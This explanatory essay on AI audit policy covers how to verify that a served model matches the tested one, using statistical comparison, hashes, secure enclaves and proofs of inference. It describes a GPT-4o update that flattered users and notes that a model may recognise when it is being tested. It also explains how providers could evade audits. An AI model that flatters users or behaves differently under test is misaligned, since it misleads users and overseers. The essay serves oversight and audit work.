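Competing proposals for a federal law include the FRONTIER Act, an outline for a SAFE AI Act, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately until Politico published it in October 2026. Any such law has to specify who picks the evaluators, whether they need a licence, and what happens after a bad result.

If developers pick and pay their evaluators, a strict evaluator risks losing customers to a lenient one. New York's hiring audits have this weakness. Licensing evaluators would help, since the government could withdraw the licence of one that did poor work. But it would also shrink the already small pool of evaluators and give whoever issues the licences some control over what evaluators are willing to report. Assigning evaluators to developers at random from an approved list would remove much of the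 pressure to be lenient, though this would need a longer list than anyone could draw up today.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

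| Arrangement | Who tests | What the government can do after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA, with other agencies | Ask for up to 30 days' access and help choose early users |
| American and British institutes | Government researchers | Tell the developer |
| EU rules | The developer, generally with outside evaluators | Order changes or withdrawal, and fine the developer |
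| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a licence | Ask a court to block the model |

A court would protect developers from an administration that wanted to punish them for other reasons, a plausible worry for a company the government has already designated a supply-chain risk. But "imminent" would be very hard to prove with existing tests. An evaluator can show that a model broke into a practice network. The government's lawyers would also have to show that someone was about to do the same to a real network, with catastrophic results. By the time they had that evidence, blocking the release might no longer help.

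## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company reduced the problem two days later by changing the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. Within a week the name "GPT-4o" had referred to an old model, a new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. A laboratory that had tested GPT-4o in March could not have told from the name whether its result still applied.

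Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025 for a different reason. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the model. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. Engineers exposed it when they rewrote some code to fix a mismatch in numerical precision.

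The last two faults were in the software that turns a model's calculations into words. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, could have been identical to the tested ones throughout. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### Weights, system and behaviour

Anyone who wants to rely on an old test result needs to check whether the weights are the same, whether the whole system (including its instructions, filters, tools and numerical precision) is the same, and whether the system still meets the criterion.

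Whether the weights are the same, whether the system is the same and whether it still passes its tests are questions that can have different answers. OpenAI's change of instructions on 27 April altered the system but not the weights. A provider might quantise the weights (store them less precisely) to save money, and the system could still meet every pass mark. An unchanged system can also fail its criterion once people use it differently.

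### Comparing answers from outside

Someone who uses a model over the internet normally sees only its answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because a provider can instruct it to give another model's name. Comparing individual answers doesn't work either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) asked commercial services and their own copies of the same models 100 questions, with random word choice switched off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in how chips and software do the arithmetic.

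An auditor can instead collect many answers from the served model and many from a trusted reference, and ask whether both sets could have come from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. One useful measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

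Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers to the same question from the reference model, *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the served model, *k* scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average. If the models are identical, the MMD is zero.

Suppose the question allows only "yes" or "no", and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reference answers "yes" 70% of the time and the served model 50%. Two reference answers match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), two served answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer matches a served answer 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

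The MMD calculated from real samples is slightly off zero even when the models are identical. The auditor therefore shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this method for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their similarity score counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a quantised or watermarked model about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting a mild loss of precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

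The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a 1% false alarm rate, so fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's answers differed from those of the Llama model it claimed to offer about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed. The team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

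A detected difference is not necessarily a fault. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the MMD and the gap in accuracy (R² = 0.39), so a service could fail the comparison and still write code as well as the original. The test also can't show whether the weights, the instructions or the precision changed.

Outsiders have no reference weights for a closed model, but they can use earlier answers from the same service as a reference. A government laboratory could save several thousand answers during its official test for this purpose.

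### How a provider can beat the comparison

The MMD is a squared distance, so it is poor at detecting a model that a provider substitutes only some of the time. In the yes-or-no example, suppose the provider sends 20% of requests to the altered model and the rest to the real one. The share of yes answers is then 66% instead of 70%, and the MMD is 0.0032, a 25th of the 0.08 it would be if every request went to the altered model. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Claude's routing error did at first, the MMD would be about 16,000 times smaller than if the fault affected all of them.

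Cai and colleagues confirmed the problem in an experiment. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, the test did no better than chance. They also found that its power was below 20% on smaller models, even without mixing. Gao and colleagues' median includes watermarking and harsher quantisation, which may explain part of the gap.

A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's questions, perhaps because they come from a public benchmark, and send only those to the real model. In this case the company rather than the model recognises the test, as Volkswagen's engineers did. Auditors can make this harder by sending secret questions from ordinary accounts.

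The probabilities that a model assigns to each word reveal much more about which model is in use than the words alone do. But an auditor needs the reference weights to use them, and several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon, didn't disclose the probabilities in March 2025.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixing directly. It studies relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models, and covers 16 models from ten families. It tests for substitution and estimates what share of requests a relay diverts to a different model.

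Even a perfect two-sample test would not show which model produced a particular answer. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checking a distribution of answers from checking a particular output. A person refused a loan because of one answer would need evidence of which model produced it, and only the provider can supply that evidence.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A laboratory could publish the hash of the weights it tested, and anyone with a model file could check whether its hash matches. A computer that processes 1 GB a second would hash even a 140 GB model in under two and a half minutes.

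A remote user doesn't have the file and must trust the provider to load it for every request. The hash also covers only the components that were included when it was computed. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) hash the main weights and some numerical settings of their models. They point out that a register of approved models would also have to fix the software version, the rules for choosing words, and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. For a chatbot, the register would also need to fix the standing instructions and filters.

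*TOPLOC* applies a similar idea to the model's intermediate values. The provider stores a fingerprint of these values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and an auditor who has the weights recomputes the values to check them against the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. A regulator could use it on a closed model only if the provider handed over a copy of the weights.

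### Secure hardware

Some processors contain a secure enclave, an area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed hash, called an attestation, lets a remote user check which program and weights are running.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link a test result to a served model. The provider loads its weights and the auditor loads the test questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test. Later, another enclave checks that it has loaded the same model before it answers users, and signs each answer with the score. The provider never sees the questions, so unlike Chinese providers with their own question banks, it can't train on them.

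Their prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the unquantised model on a graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave. Using the slow processors without an enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times as much as the GPU, so the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Cai and colleagues measured a newer GPU with its own secure mode, also on an 8-billion-parameter model. With 64 requests at once, the secure mode reduced tokens per second by less than 3%.

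Cost is therefore not a serious obstacle for a model that fits on one chip. The largest models need many chips, however, and in mid-2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation.

Hardware attestation requires users to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Users also need to know what the attested software does, and they can learn very little about that from the hash of a secret program.

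One option in the design weakens the link between test and use. A provider may have a quantised copy tested and then serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from it. In the prototype, the quantised copy scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, and the unquantised model scored 58.9% under somewhat different settings. If the pass mark were 55%, the copy would fail and the original would pass, so the attestation doesn't justify applying the copy's result to the original.

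Attestation could have flagged the software changes behind Claude's faults, because the new code would have had a different hash. It would also have flagged every harmless change, so somebody would still have to decide which changes require a new test, just as somebody must decide which changes count as substantial modifications under the EU AI Act.

### Proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that particular weights produced a particular answer. Checking the proof doesn't require trusting a chip and takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

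Lim and Yong describe a simple check that shows how this is possible. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). Suppose a provider claims that *Y* = *WX*, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 125 billion steps (5,000³). A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and compare *Yr* with *W*(*Xr*), which takes about 75 million steps (3 × 5,000²). If *Y* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the errors would have to cancel out for a list the provider couldn't predict.

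Full proof systems use related random checks for every step of the model's computation. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash does, so the checker doesn't need a copy of them. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of inference far too slow for language models, citing one that took 41 minutes for a small image classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds, but it gives up the full cryptographic guarantee and relies on assumptions about how separable different computations are.

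Three systems from autumn 2026 handle larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported that it takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary use of the model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that runs on a single GPU and compared it with FlashProve. Lim and Yong reduced the computing needed by proving only a random sample of the steps.

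| System | Largest model | Cost of proof | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 70 to 95 times ordinary use | By default, a proof covers one token |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary use, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Repeated proofs gradually reveal the weights |
| Sampled proofs | 70 billion parameters | 21 minutes for one run | 158 of the 163 parts of the calculation go unproved |

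Sable's proofs cover every word of a reply, including the random word choices. They would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now they suit open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but it doesn't check random word choice, and Solberg notes that a reply cut short passes as a complete, shorter one.

The sampled method always proves the first and last parts of the calculation and picks three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of catching it, or 1.9%, and it would take 160 separate audits of the same fault to raise the chance to 95%. The provider must also commit to the whole calculation before anyone draws the sample. If the provider can generate the sample itself, it can redraw until the sample misses the false part.

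These proofs apply to a modified version of the model. Ordinary chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the provider has to convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic and serve that version. Solberg found that the converted 32-billion-parameter model's most likely next word matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Converting two other models lowered their scores on knowledge and mathematics tests by less than two percentage points. A laboratory that wants to rely on these proofs should therefore test the converted model.

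The user must still trust the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and whoever records which commitment belongs to the tested model. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover a filter that edits the answer afterwards.

### Random proofs for regulators

None of the Chinese, American, British or EU rules in the earlier sections requires providers of remotely served models to supply an attestation or a proof of inference. The closest equivalent is the software number declared for cars under UN rules. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check whether companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

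Proving every answer would be far too expensive at present, but an inspector could demand proofs for a random sample. If a provider used the wrong model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The provider would have to commit to each answer's calculation when it gave the answer, before it knew which answers the inspector would choose. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 7% to 10% to the provider's computing bill. These checks would catch a provider that gives auditors a better model than it gives customers.

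### The same system with different users

Even if every hash, attestation and proof is valid and the system is exactly the one that passed, its behaviour can stop meeting the criterion because its users, or what they ask of it, can change. OpenAI noted in its review of the GPT-4o episode that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

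Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.5% of factual questions and 8% of personal ones, and the limit is 1% overall. If 2% of questions are personal when it is tested, its overall rate is 0.65% and it passes. If that share later rises to 20%, the rate reaches 2%, twice the limit, even though the model's weights have not changed. This effect is called drift and is described in the section on medical devices.

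The chatbot's surroundings can also change. If it searches the web, a proof can show that its answer follows from the pages it found, but not that those pages are true. Even if the weights are identical, the model may recognize when it is being tested.

Proof of identity also cannot fix a test that measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's scored evaluations of the flattering update generally looked good, and an enclave would have attested those scores accurately, but none of the checks before launch measured flattery. The people who tried the update in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

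To find out whether a system still meets its criterion, testers have to retest it on questions like those people now ask. After faults in its own systems, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Choosing suitable questions requires some knowledge of what customers ask, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit its engineers' access to conversations, which slowed its investigation of the faults. An outside tester would probably see even less, and would need users to volunteer their conversations or the provider to supply summaries of what people ask.
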